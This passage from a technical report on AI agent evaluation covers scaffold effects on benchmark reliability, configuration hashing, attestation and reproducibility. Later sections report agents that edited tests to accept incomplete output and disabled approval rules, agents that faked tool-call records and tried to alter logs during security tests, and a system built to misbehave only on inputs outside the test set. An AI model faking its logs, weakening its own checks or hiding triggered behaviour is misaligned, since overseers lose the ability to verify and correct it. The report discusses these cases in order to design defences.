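Kapoor and colleagues also use this benchmark to illustrate how much scaffolds affect cost. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 with accuracy within two points of GPT-5's. The two agents differ in both model and scaffold, so the comparison can't show how much of the ninefold difference in cost comes from either.

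### Reliability for systems and for models

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use a later and larger release of the leaderboard's data to ask which rankings would hold up if the test conditions changed. Their method, generalizability theory, comes from educational testing, where a pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the question and the marker. The theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how much each source contributes and how many questions or markers a dependable result would need. Hardy and colleagues treat models as the pupils, tasks as the questions and scaffolds as the markers.

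The data consist of 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues count each reasoning-effort level as a separate model. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so they model the log-odds of success, where p is the probability that model m in scaffold s solves task t:

log[p/(1 − p)] = β + u(t) + u(m) + u(s) + u(tm) + u(ts) + u(ms)

β sets the overall level. The next three terms are the task's difficulty, the model's general strength and the scaffold's general strength. The last three are interactions, so u(ms) is the extra advantage or disadvantage of a particular model in a particular scaffold. Each u term has a variance, such as σ²(M) for models and σ²(MS) for the fit between models and scaffolds. The remaining variation is the error variance, σ²(E), which the logistic model fixes at π²/3, or about 3.29.

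*Reliability* is the share of the variation in observed standings that reflects the differences the tester wants to know about. It runs from 0 to 1. For a ranking of models based on n tasks and k scaffolds, the formula is

R(model) = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(TM)/n + σ²(MS)/k + σ²(E)/(nk)].

When models are compared on the same scaffold, the scaffold's general strength doesn't affect the comparison, because it raises or lowers every model's score equally. But some models fit the scaffold better than others, and this introduces error that can rank the wrong model first.

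For a ranking of complete systems, each consisting of one model in one scaffold, the same fit becomes part of what the tester wants to know:

R(system) = [σ²(M) + σ²(S) + σ²(MS)] / [σ²(M) + σ²(S) + σ²(MS) + (σ²(TM) + σ²(TS) + σ²(E))/n].

The same data therefore give very different reliabilities. The table shows the median estimates for each benchmark. Its last column gives the reliability a ranking of models would reach with unlimited tasks of the same kind.

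| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
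| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems, so a new set of similar tasks would rank them in much the same order, but it ranges from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Reliability is the squared correlation between the observed score and the quantity it is meant to measure, so a value of 0.148 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.38.

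Hardy and colleagues also estimate how well two scaffolds would agree on the order of the models if both ran the same tasks. They call this inter-scaffold reliability:

R(between scaffolds) = [σ²(M) + σ²(TM)/n] / [σ²(M) + σ²(TM)/n + σ²(MS) + σ²(E)/n].

It is lowest on Online Mind2Web, at 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577), and highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947). The low value fits the split between Claude and OpenAI models that Kapoor and colleagues saw on Online Mind2Web, but both intervals are wide.

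At both extremes, the inter-scaffold figure almost equals the reliability for models (0.151 against 0.148 at the low end, 0.852 against 0.841 at the high end). The formulas predict this when k is 1, so the published reliabilities for models appear to describe a ranking from a single scaffold, which is how most leaderboards rank models. Testing each model in more scaffolds should raise the reliability.

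### Why more tasks don't settle the question

The benchmarks with the most tasks do poorly in the table. USACO has 307 and Online Mind2Web has 300, yet both rank models far less reliably than CORE-Bench Hard does with 45. The formula for models explains why. As n grows, every term divided by n shrinks towards zero, and the reliability approaches a ceiling:

σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MS)/k].

The remaining error depends only on the number of scaffolds, so adding tasks doesn't reduce it. Similarly, if a teacher marks neat handwriting generously, giving that teacher more essays measures the preference more exactly without removing it, but adding a second teacher would help. Across the nine benchmarks, the largest gain in reliability for models from unlimited tasks would be 0.097, on τ-bench Airline.

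If the fit between model and scaffold varies as much as the models' general strength, so that σ²(MS) = σ²(M), the ceiling is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 with one scaffold, 1/(1 + 1/2) = 0.67 with two, and 1/(1 + 1/6) = 0.86 with six. SWE-bench Verified Mini is close to this case if its ceiling of 0.552 refers to one scaffold. If the ceiling for Online Mind2Web also refers to one scaffold, the fit there varies about 5.5 times as much as general strength, and six scaffolds would raise the ceiling only to about 0.52.

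Adding benchmarks can help where adding tasks can't. Hardy and colleagues fit a second model to all nine benchmarks together, with extra terms for models that do unusually well on a particular benchmark (σ²(BM)) or in a particular scaffold on a particular benchmark (σ²(BMS)). With b benchmarks and unlimited tasks, the ceiling becomes

σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(BM)/b + σ²(MS)/k + σ²(BMS)/(bk)].

Their estimates are about 0.61 for σ²(M), 0.27 for σ²(BM), 0.13 for σ²(MS) and 0.30 for σ²(BMS). With one benchmark and one scaffold, the ceiling is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30), or about 0.46. With nine benchmarks it is about 0.76. Hardy and colleagues project slightly lower values, 0.44 and 0.75, when the same limited number of tasks is concentrated in one benchmark or spread over nine. Adding a second scaffold on all nine benchmarks would raise the ceiling to about 0.84.

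Spreading the tasks also saves money. Running the full set of benchmarks costs more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and still reach a projected reliability of 0.71. When Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, though the leading model stayed the same in only 83% of draws.

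Zhang and colleagues argue that adding more benchmarks won't average away the scaffold's influence, because each benchmark brings its own undisclosed scaffold and the effects of those scaffolds don't average to zero. A nonzero average matters less for rankings than for absolute scores, because an effect that all models share cancels when we compare them. Their argument is stronger when different models ran in different scaffolds, as happens when someone collects scores from separate papers. Hardy and colleagues avoid this problem because nine models appear on every benchmark and one scaffold appears on eight, so they can trace differences through shared models and scaffolds. If each model had run only in its own scaffold, no statistical method could separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

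The pooled data don't settle whether models or scaffolds matter more in general. Hardy and colleagues put the probability that model variance exceeds scaffold variance at about 50%. Zhang and colleagues' proposed refutation relies on this comparison of main effects, but it calls for comparable models, and the leaderboard's models differ too much in strength to qualify. The result is clearer for individual tasks, with an 84% probability that success on a given task depends more on which scaffold the agent uses than on which model. Two scaffolds can therefore have similar total scores while solving different tasks.

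### How far to trust these estimates

Two or three scaffolds per benchmark is a small sample for estimating how scaffolds vary in general. The sample isn't random either, because most pairs compare a specialised scaffold with a generalist one, and developers often build a scaffold and a benchmark together. Model rankings might be much more similar between two scaffolds that are finished products.

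Some benchmarks contain even less information than the table suggests. For USACO, Hardy and colleagues count 13 models but only 14 pairings of model and scaffold, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. For SWE-bench Verified Mini, they count 24 models and 26 pairings, so two models ran in both, although Kapoor and colleagues report 12 comparisons on that benchmark. With so little overlap, the estimated fit between models and scaffolds depends heavily on the statistical assumptions.

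In the τ-bench Airline estimate, part of the disagreement between scaffolds may come from leaked answers. Kapoor and colleagues excluded one scaffold after they found that its example prompts contained tasks from the benchmark, but Hardy and colleagues still list that scaffold in their data.

Reliability can also be low because the models are about equally strong. σ²(M) is then small, and even an excellent benchmark will rank them unreliably. The broad contrast between systems and models doesn't depend on these details, because the fit between model and scaffold counts as error when comparing models but not when comparing systems. The exact figure for any one benchmark is much less certain.

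Results on other benchmarks give the pooled estimates some support. Hardy and colleagues compared their estimated model strengths with results on four other agent benchmarks, leaving out the leaderboard's own version of any benchmark that overlapped. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the leaderboard's scores. However, each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and they could not rule out that the two methods do equally well on any of the four benchmarks.

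All these figures concern rankings. A rule such as "deploy only if the agent solves 80% of tasks" needs reliable absolute scores, for which the scaffold's general strength and the difficulty of the chosen tasks also count as sources of error. The reliability of models' absolute scores was lower than that of their rankings on all nine benchmarks, and close to zero on several. A regulator could therefore have good evidence that one model outperforms another without having good evidence that either passes a threshold.

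### Three test designs

Evaluators can compare agents by using the same scaffold for every model, running several models in each of several scaffolds, or testing products as vendors ship them.

| Design | What the tester varies | Claim it supports | In the example table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scaffold | The model | A beats B in scaffold X | 70 against 60 |
| Factorial | Model and scaffold, in combination | A beats B on average over these scaffolds, and by how much the gap changes | All four scores |
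| Products as shipped | The whole system | This product beats that one | 70 against 58 |

A **fixed-scaffold** design runs every model in the same scaffold. *Claw-Eval* uses this design, and Zhu and colleagues argue for a unified framework. The design needs only one set of runs per model, and it removes the scaffold's general strength from the comparison.

Using the same scaffold for every model does not remove the effect of how well each model fits it. If model A wins with scaffold X and model B wins with scaffold Y, neither scaffold is neutral merely because every model uses it. Zhang and colleagues also object that a universal standard would shut out real improvements to scaffolds, and they doubt that vendors would adopt one, since vendors compete on their scaffolds.

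They also cite a LangChain scaffold as evidence of poor fit. Its developers had tuned it around one model, and it scored lower with another. That evidence is weak on its own, because the second model might be worse at the tasks. Showing a poor fit would also require running both models in a second scaffold.

A factorial design, which crosses models with scaffolds, provides that second comparison. Zhang and colleagues set the minimum at two models and two scaffolds, with the same tasks, task order, execution environment, grading and stopping rules. The scaffolds should differ in a way that could plausibly affect the result, such as how they shorten the history or report tool errors.

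The main objection is cost, which grows with the number of model and scaffold combinations. Their experiment cost only about $216 for 1,800 attempts. But one evaluation on Online Mind2Web costs over $450 on average, according to Kapoor and colleagues, so testing ten models in seven scaffolds would cost more than $31,500 before any repeats. Testing only some of the combinations can reduce this, as long as enough models and scaffolds overlap to connect the results.

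A factorial test can also give weight to combinations that nobody would use. For example, Qwen3.8-27B's poor result in Goose would enter the average as if it were a normal option. The average covers only the scaffolds in the test. For someone who will use just one of them, the relevant results are the ones for that scaffold, and a fixed-scaffold test would give the same information.

A buyer choosing between finished products can compare them as shipped, with each vendor's own model, scaffold, tools and defaults. The evaluator can still hold the tasks and grading constant.

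This design doesn't show where an advantage comes from. Suppose one vendor ships model A in scaffold X and scores 70, while another ships model B in scaffold Y and scores 58. If A would score 50 in Y and B would score 60 in X, the split of the 12-point lead depends on which part of the second product is replaced first. Replacing the model first attributes −8 points to the model and +20 to the scaffold. Replacing the scaffold first attributes +2 to the scaffold and +10 to the model. Both calculations are correct, but they need the scores for A in Y and B in X, which the product test doesn't measure.

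The high reliability that Hardy and colleagues found for systems supports this design, but buyers may not see the same reliability. The systems in the study range from weak models in unsuitable scaffolds to strong models in specialised ones, and such different systems are easy to rank. A buyer usually compares a few leading products whose scores are closer together, so the same number of tasks will rank them less reliably.

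## How a configuration hash is made and what it proves

All three designs depend on the evaluator knowing which system ran. In a factorial test, scaffold X must be the same software for model A and model B, and a buyer needs to know that the product on sale is the one that scored 70. Names are poor evidence of either, because scaffolds update themselves and providers can change the model behind a name. Comparing two evaluators' full records line by line would be slow, because the instructions and tool definitions of a large scaffold run to thousands of words. A configuration hash condenses such a record into a short string that evaluators can print beside a score and compare quickly.

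A hash function takes any sequence of bytes and returns a string of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, a widely used function, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the input is one word or a whole program. The same bytes always give the same digest. If one character of a configuration changes, the new digest looks unrelated to the old one. Cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256 also make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same digest, or to work back from a digest to an unpredictable input.

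Equal digests are therefore very strong evidence of equal bytes. What that implies about two agents depends on which bytes the evaluator chose to hash.

### A small manifest

To hash the date-repair agent, an evaluator starts with a manifest, a structured file that lists the agent's components. A first draft might look like this, with a single tool to keep it short:

```
{"started":  "7 October 2026, 09:15",
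 "api_key":  "(a secret)",
 "model":    "repair-model-latest",
 "scaffold": "repair-agent, version 2 or later",
 "settings": {"step_limit": 50, "effort": "high"},
 "tools":    [{"name": "run_tests",
               "description": "Runs the tests.",
               "permission": "automatic"}]}
```

A hash of this draft would change on every run because the draft includes the start time. Even without the start time, the hash would miss some updates that matter, because it covers only the text of each entry. "Latest" and "2 or later" refer to whatever version is current, so both entries could stay the same for a year while the model and the scaffold changed.

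The evaluator therefore replaces the alias with a dated snapshot, and the version range with the installed version and a digest, F, of the scaffold's files. Those files include the code for the test-running tool. The draft also omits the temperature, so the provider's default would apply, and it could change without any edit to the manifest. The evaluator looks up the current default and adds it to the draft.

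The evaluator must remove secrets, such as the API key (a password for the provider's service), before hashing the configuration. Otherwise, two evaluators with different keys would get different hashes for the same agent. Publishing a hash of a secret can also be unsafe, because anyone can recover a short or predictable secret by hashing guesses until one matches. Where a credential affects what the agent can do, the evaluator lists the access it grants. The evaluator also moves the start time out of the configuration and into the run record, next to the finished hash. If the scaffold inserts the date into the prompt, the evaluator can hash the prompt's template and record the date separately.

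```
{"model":    {"name": "repair-model-2026-09-01", "provider": "Example AI"},
 "scaffold": {"files": "F", "package": "repair-agent", "version": "2.3.1"},
 "settings": {"effort": "high", "step_limit": 50, "temperature": 1},
 "tools":    [{"description": "Runs the tests.",
               "name": "run_tests",
               "permission": "automatic"}]}
```

The same data can still produce different bytes if, for example, one program puts the step limit before the effort level or adds spaces after the commas and another doesn't. Canonicalisation removes such differences by fixing one way to write the data. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a study of whether financial agents repeat their behaviour, gives a typical set of rules for JSON, the format used above. The program sorts the field names, leaves out unnecessary spaces, encodes the text as UTF-8 and rejects values that JSON cannot represent.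 It keeps lists in their original order because the order of an agent's tools is part of what the model receives. It also keeps data types, so the number 50 and the text "50" stay different. Some differences can remain under these rules. For instance, Unicode allows two ways to store some accented letters, and both are valid UTF-8.

The evaluator hashes each component, lists the four component names with their digests, and hashes that list to get the overall hash. A developer might then change the tool's description from "Runs the tests." to "Runs the tests and lists any failures."

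| | Digest before | Digest after |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A | A |
| Scaffold | B | B |
| Settings | C | C |
| Tools | D | E |
| Overall hash | R | S |

Someone who has only R and S knows that the two configurations differ, but not where or by how much. The component digests show that the difference is in the tools. The reader needs the saved text to see that a few words of one description changed, because nobody can recover the text from a digest. A good record therefore includes the overall hash for quick comparison, the component digests for locating a change, and the files themselves.

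### Hashes in existing projects

In Khatchadourian's benchmark, two runs count as comparable only if they have the same test suite version, hash of the test data, model and provider identifiers, tool schemas, hashes of the system and user messages, sampling controls, limits on turns and tokens, and version of the software that connects the agent to the test. This list covers both the agent and the evaluation apparatus, as it should for comparing results. To recognise the same agent across benchmarks, evaluators need a separate hash of the agent alone, because otherwise a corrected test case would make the same agent look like a new one.

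The same work shows how easily two correct hashes can differ. In two of its studies, the canonical text ends with a line break before hashing, and in a third it doesn't, so identical data gives different digests. Khatchadourian does not compare hashes across the studies. Anyone who publishes a configuration hash should state the exact encoding rule, since even an invisible character changes the hash.

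His older records contain a more serious error. The logs for two Claude models listed a temperature of zero, but the requests omitted it, so the provider's default applied. A hash of the logged settings would have matched the intended configuration but not the one that ran. Evaluators can catch errors like this by hashing the request that the scaffold actually sends, after removing secrets, as well as the configuration file.

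*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype registry where people publish agents for others to find and reuse. The registry checks each manifest against a schema, canonicalises it and stores it under its hash. Anyone who downloads the manifest can recompute the hash and compare it with the registry's copy. Information that changes over time, such as whether a version is out of date, stays outside the hashed file. The registry also stores evidence records, each tied to one agent version and one manifest hash. A record for a benchmark run contains the version of the test software, the inputs and random seeds, and hashes of the outputs.

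Tying a score to a manifest digest in this way would let a leaderboard show exactly which declared configuration earned it. But the sample manifest that Pautsch and colleagues print identifies the agent's running service by web address, so the operator can change the program behind that address without changing the hash. Their evaluation tests how well the registry finds suitable agents and does not test whether the hashing works in practice. They planned signature checks for early 2026.

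Some benchmarks hash mainly the test materials. In *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza (2026) compare tools that search code for security flaws, including one that their own company develops. Their manifest contains a hash of the answer key, the exact version of each of 26 code repositories, and a hash of the default prompt for language-model scanners. A change to the answer key would alter the manifest, but a new release of a scanner might not, because the default prompt is the only part of the tested systems that the manifest covers.

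Hashes are also hard to add after a run. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) keeps finished runs for others to audit, and its software checks each one against fingerprints of the task and of everything the agent could see. Older records lack these fingerprints, so someone has to verify the versions separately.

The manifest a developer publishes with a release can differ from the configuration in use, because users change settings, attach tools and add their own instructions. Gertler and colleagues therefore propose a second record, made at the start of each run, containing a copy or hash of every field's current value. Claude Code, their worked example, does not produce this record automatically. The proposal also requires developers to keep the files behind any hashes, so that authorised reviewers can inspect private prompts without the public seeing them.

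### What a hash can show that a test cannot

In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) use a benchmark called DIB-Bench and a short proof to explain why the hash matters even if two configurations behave the same way on every test.

The proof concerns an original system A, a changed system B and a distribution D of test inputs. Total variation, TV, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of outputs, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The average distance over the test inputs is

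ε = E[TV(A(x), B(x))], with x drawn from D.

For any test that looks only at N outputs, whether it uses fixed rules, a human reader or a language model,

|P(test flags B) − P(test flags A)| ≤ Nε.

Comparing two hashes requires no outputs, while a test that relies on outputs can miss a slight change. If ε is 0.001 and the evaluator collects 100 outputs, even the best possible test can flag the changed system at most 10 percentage points more often than it flags the original. If ε is zero, collecting more outputs doesn't help.

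Su and colleagues also prove that when ε is above zero, some test can tell the systems apart with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². The evaluator has to choose a test that measures the right difference, and may not know in advance what that difference is. In ordinary maintenance ε is seldom exactly zero, so the case where no test can tell the systems apart matters mostly when a change affects only inputs that the benchmark lacks.

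The researchers altered one listed component of an agent at a time, in ways meant to leave correct answers intact. They also built a version that misbehaved only on inputs outside the test set. Three scorers then judged 7,560 outputs from altered and unaltered systems.

| Scorer | Accepted from unaltered systems | Accepted from altered systems |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 97.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 99.9% | 89.3% |
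| GPT-5-nano as judge | 99.7% | 94.1% |

Su and colleagues conclude that stronger judges notice less, because the share of altered outputs accepted rises with the strength of the judge. The evidence for that trend is weaker than their title suggests. Both language models also accepted more of the unaltered outputs than the rules did, and the gap between the two acceptance rates is 9.0 points for the rules, 10.6 for Qwen3-8B and 5.6 for GPT-5-nano. Only GPT-5-nano separated the altered systems from the unaltered ones less well than the rules did. The table does show convincingly that a good score is weak evidence of which system produced it. When the researchers asked GPT-5-nano to flag outputs that looked as if they came from a changed system, it flagged 54.0% of the outputs from unaltered systems and slightly fewer from two of the altered ones.

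The version built to misbehave on other inputs made the same decisions as the original throughout the ordinary test set. On 58 inputs outside that set, 81% of its outputs were harmful with one model, and the rate ranged from 48% to 100% across three models. Comparing component hashes detected this change and every other change in the main experiment, and each time the mismatched hash belonged to the component the researchers had altered. This result was guaranteed, because they altered only components that the manifest listed.

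### Coverage

Su and colleagues also tested the opposite case by changing things that their manifest left out. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.7 altered 33.3% of the outputs on 120 tasks. Changing the chat template, the fixed text that a program wraps around each message before the model receives it, altered 77.5%. The hashes still matched after both changes. In replications with other models and random seeds, unlisted changes altered between 15.8% and 100% of outputs, and the hashes matched every time.

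So a matching hash means that the listed components are the same, and readers need to see the list to know what a match proves. Su and colleagues recommend publishing the list with the score. The experiments in earlier sections suggest entries that are easy to forget, including the cap on a single response, the size of the context window, the network rules, the container's memory limit, the tool definitions the model received and the contents of the agent's memory at the start.

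Compiling a complete list is harder than computing the digest. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) studied approvals for software deployments, where a reviewer approves one file but the deployment also reads many others. Hossen asked two programming agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, to decide which files an approval should cover and to compute a single digest for the set. The prompt told them to sort the file paths, write each one next to its file's digest, and hash the resulting list.

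In 61 of 62 records, the digest was correct for the files the agent had chosen. In the other record, the agent had put "./" in front of every path, which refers to the same files but changes the bytes being hashed. The agents were much less consistent in choosing files. For one cloud deployment, 16 runs from identical starting files produced five different sets. Codex chose the 43 files in Hossen's hand-checked list all eight times. Claude Code chose four different sets in eight runs, and two of its records left out all 42 files that define the cloud resources. Both of those records had valid digests, so a program that checked only the digest would have accepted any later change to the resources.

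Across all four tasks, 59 of the 62 records covered every file on the hand-checked lists, but only 24 contained nothing else. The second figure depends on which files the auditor counts as correct. For one task, the agents included a whole directory that the deployment software does load, and counting that directory as correct raises the number of exact records to 40. People also found it difficult to list the files. When Hossen checked 30 candidate lists by following each reference from file to file, he left 8 unchanged, corrected 12 and dropped 10, most of them because he could not complete the list.

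His tasks concern deployment approvals, and an agent's configuration may be easier or harder to list, but the remedy applies to agents too. The checking program should compute the digest itself and take the list of files from a source it can verify, such as the deployment software's record of what it reads. For a tested agent, the scaffold could log every file it loads and every request it sends, and the evaluator could compare that log with the manifest.

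A correct hash can also be attached to the wrong result. *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) describes a system for assessing agents that act on stored records, such as refunds. Gao deliberately introduced faults into 48 copies of evidence from finished runs, and some of the faults broke the link between the evidence and its run, random seed or task specification. A check that looked only at hashes missed 36 of these broken links. Because Gao created the faults, the number doesn't measure how often they occur, but it shows that intact files are not enough. The record also has to state which run, agent and task version each digest belongs to, and software has to check those links.

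Two runs of an agent can differ even when the manifest is complete and its links are correct. Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 financial cases with the same prompts, tools and settings. He measured agreement as the share of repeats that gave the most common result, which cannot fall below a third with three repeats. On cases with usable records, agreement on the final decision was 95.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 94.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement on the full sequence of tool calls, including their inputs and results, was only 51.5% and 45.0%. Each model's repeats would have had the same configuration hash, so measuring how much an agent varies still requires repeated runs.

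### Harmless changes

Correcting a typo changes a configuration hash just as switching models does, so a mismatch often won't matter. In the DIB-Bench experiments, Su and colleagues rephrased the system prompt without changing its meaning and, separately, installed a minor update to one of the program's dependencies. Both changes altered the hash, but neither affected any decision on 120 tasks. Replications with other models gave the same result.

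Zero changes in 120 decisions is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%. The tasks were also short, with answers of at most 160 tokens. A programming agent makes many choices in a row, so a small difference in wording has more chances to affect the result. The study of MCP servers found that descriptions that look equivalent to a person can change which tool a model selects. Evaluators therefore can't safely set the hashing program to ignore rewording. It is better to let the hash change and have someone judge whether the difference calls for new tests.

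The number of false alarms and missed changes depends heavily on what goes into the manifest. Hossen measured this in 5,251 recorded changes to 20 public code repositories. A hash of the whole repository would have changed every time. A hash of only the approved file would have changed 246 times, missing 296 of the 542 changes that affected something the deployment reads. A hash of exactly the relevant files would have changed only those 542 times, or for about one in ten changes.

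One repository accounted for 130 of the 296 missed changes, and without it the share missed falls from 54.6% to 43.6%. The rates for agent configurations may be quite different, because a scaffold under active development changes often and a customer's settings may not. In either case, a narrow manifest produces fewer alarms partly because it misses real changes. An evaluator who can't list the relevant files exactly is better off including too many and reviewing the extra mismatches. Component digests make that review quick.

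### Weights that outsiders cannot hash

Anyone who downloads open weights can hash the files. The weights of a commercial model stay on the provider's machines, so an outside evaluator can hash only the model's name and the identifier the provider returns with each response. In Khatchadourian's tests of GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the returned identifiers matched the requested ones. This rules out only a substitution that the provider would have disclosed in the identifier.

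Running the model locally removes most of this uncertainty, but some can remain if requests don't identify the exact weights. For another experiment, Khatchadourian ran two small models on a local server and checked the server's list of models against saved digests before and after every turn. But he requested the models by tag, a name that can point to different files at different times, so he notes that the checks don't prove which weights answered any particular request. Requesting the model by its digest would solve this problem on servers that allow it.

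Evaluators can look for indirect evidence in a hosted model's behaviour. Su and colleagues tried to recognise three models from their answers to 40 selected questions and succeeded 76.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Two of the models gave identical answers to 37.5% of the questions, even though one was about four and a half times the size of the other. Evaluators can also track log probabilities, as Chauvin and colleagues did. Both methods examine only the model, so they would miss a change to the tools or instructions.

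The model entry in a manifest is therefore often weaker evidence than the entries around it. If the date-repair agent uses a hosted model, digest A in the table is a hash of the name "repair-model-2026-09-01" and the provider, while digest B is a hash of the scaffold's bytes. Su and colleagues suggest recording how the evaluator obtained each entry. A reader could then see that a match on A shows only that both evaluators requested the same snapshot.

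### Agents that change themselves

A hash taken at the start of a run describes the agent as it was then. Programming agents can now edit their own instructions, tools and settings, and some scaffolds encourage this so that the agent improves with use. Gertler and colleagues give the example of an agent that first edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally disables the approval rule for that tool. Each step might look minor by itself, but together they leave the agent with weaker checks and more power, and the starting hash does not record these changes.

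They propose three records besides those for the release and the start of the run. The first states in advance which parts may change. The second logs each material change as it happens, with the old and new values, who or what requested it, who authorised it, how long it lasted and whether anyone reversed it. The third describes the configuration at the end. A change is material if it affects any of the eight harness components, the choice of model, or the ability to keep and undo changes, so the log need not include every tool call.

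Hashing can reveal later edits to such a log. If the run starts with hash R, the recorder hashes R together with the first change to get T, then hashes T together with the second change to get U. If someone later rewrites the first entry, the log no longer matches T and U. An agent that controls the whole log could recompute both, so the recorder has to send each new hash somewhere the agent cannot write. Gertler and colleagues likewise want the log outside the agent's reach, because an agent that can disable an approval could also leave that change out of the log.

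Protected storage doesn't guarantee that the log was complete when it was stored. Khatchadourian tested this by deleting tool calls from the records of 48 runs. The damaged records were still well formed, and repeats of the same case agreed perfectly because each had lost the same calls. A check for required tools caught only half of the damaged records. Comparing them with a second log, made as each tool finished, caught all of them. Both logs came from the same program, so the comparison would have missed a fault that affected both.

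Gertler and colleagues report on an independent investigation of OpenAI's agents after the agents compromised outside systems during security tests in July 2026. The agents had shared methods for faking tool calls, so that the recorded commands differed from those that ran. Roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained such fakes, all on a small scale. The investigators also saw attempts to alter earlier entries but did not establish that any succeeded. Nobody has shown that the agents hid changes to their own configuration, but a configuration log in the same environment would have faced the same risk of tampering.

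Self-modification also makes it less clear which configuration a score describes. If the date-repair agent rewrites its instructions halfway through a benchmark, the early and late tasks test different configurations. The score is best read as describing the starting configuration together with its rules for changing itself. Nobody has tested the final configuration on the whole benchmark. Evaluators who want a score for it can freeze it, hash it and run the benchmark again.

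### Signatures and attestation

A digital signature adds evidence of who computed the hash. The signer signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly that digest. If an evaluator signs the overall hash R together with a score, nobody can later attach the score to configuration S without invalidating the signature. A signed manifest for each tool version works the same way. The signer can still be mistaken or dishonest about what ran.

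Su and colleagues rank evidence about a configuration by strength, starting with a manifest that the developer or evaluator declares. Stronger evidence comes from build provenance, a signed record of how a program was built from its source code, in formats that software companies already use, such as in-toto and SLSA. Runtime attestation is stronger still. A protected chip records digests of the software that a machine loads, then signs them with a key that the software cannot read. A remote evaluator can compare the signed digests with the expected ones.

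| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Declared hash | Two records list the same bytes | Whether the record matches what ran |
| Signed hash | The key holder issued this record, and nobody has altered it since | Whether the record was true |
| Build provenance | This source code and build process produced the program | Whether that program ran in the test |
| Runtime attestation | This machine loaded the listed software | Anything the chip did not measure, including remote services and many later changes |

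Attestation could eventually help with hosted weights. Su and colleagues cite Cai and colleagues, who found that statistical tests of a model's outputs need many queries and miss subtle substitutions. Cai and colleagues suggest running models in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that support attestation. A provider could then prove which weights it had loaded without releasing them. The provider would have to cooperate, and outsiders would need a published digest to compare against. Without that digest, they could confirm that the model had stayed the same between two tests, but not which model it was.

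For an agent that changes during a run, Gertler and colleagues would use attestation at startup to identify both the initial configuration and the program that logs later changes. Regular checks of the log against the system's actual state would then have to reveal any gaps. They also want the log to list the parts of the system that nobody can observe, such as a remote tool's internal code.

None of these methods helps if the files change after the check. Hossen describes a deployment that reads the files again after a program has verified their digest, so someone could edit them in between. His solution is to run directly from the verified copy. An evaluator can do the same by putting the scaffold, its tools and its instructions into a read-only container image, hashing it, and starting every trial from the image with that digest.

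## Why results fail to reproduce when the unit is loosely defined

Suppose a paper reports that the date-repair agent solved 60 of 100 tasks, and a second team runs the same benchmark and gets 48. The second team may have used a different model version, scaffold release or grader, or the difference may be due to chance. If the paper names only the model and the benchmark, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

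### Recomputing, rerunning and confirming

People who say they want to reproduce a result may have any of three checks in mind.

| Check | What it needs | For the date-repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the number | The saved runs, the grader's code and the rule that turns grades into a score | Grade the 100 saved repairs again |
| Rerunning the system | The full configuration in working order, the same tasks and apparatus, and enough repeats to measure noise | Have the same agent make 100 new repairs |
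| Confirming the conclusion | A claim precise enough to test elsewhere, and a second system that differs in known ways | Test whether a search tool that helped this agent also helps one with another model |

Recomputing the score needs no model if the grader is ordinary code, and it should give exactly 60 again. A rerun will rarely match exactly, because agents vary between runs. Confirming the finding doesn't require the original software, but a failure to confirm it is harder to interpret. For example, if the search tool doesn't help the other model, the original finding may still be correct for the first one.

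A team can pass one check and fail another. For example, it may be able to recompute a score of 60 from saved files years after the agent has stopped working. A rerun can also repeat a mistake in the grader.

### How much benchmark papers disclose

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examines whether readers can tell what researchers ran. It covers the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older language model tests, along with the public code for each. Each paper is scored on five fields, with 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none.

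| Field | What the auditors looked for | Agent benchmarks | Older tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, choice of tasks, grader version | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | Scaffold version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, digest of the environment image | 0.44 | Not applicable |
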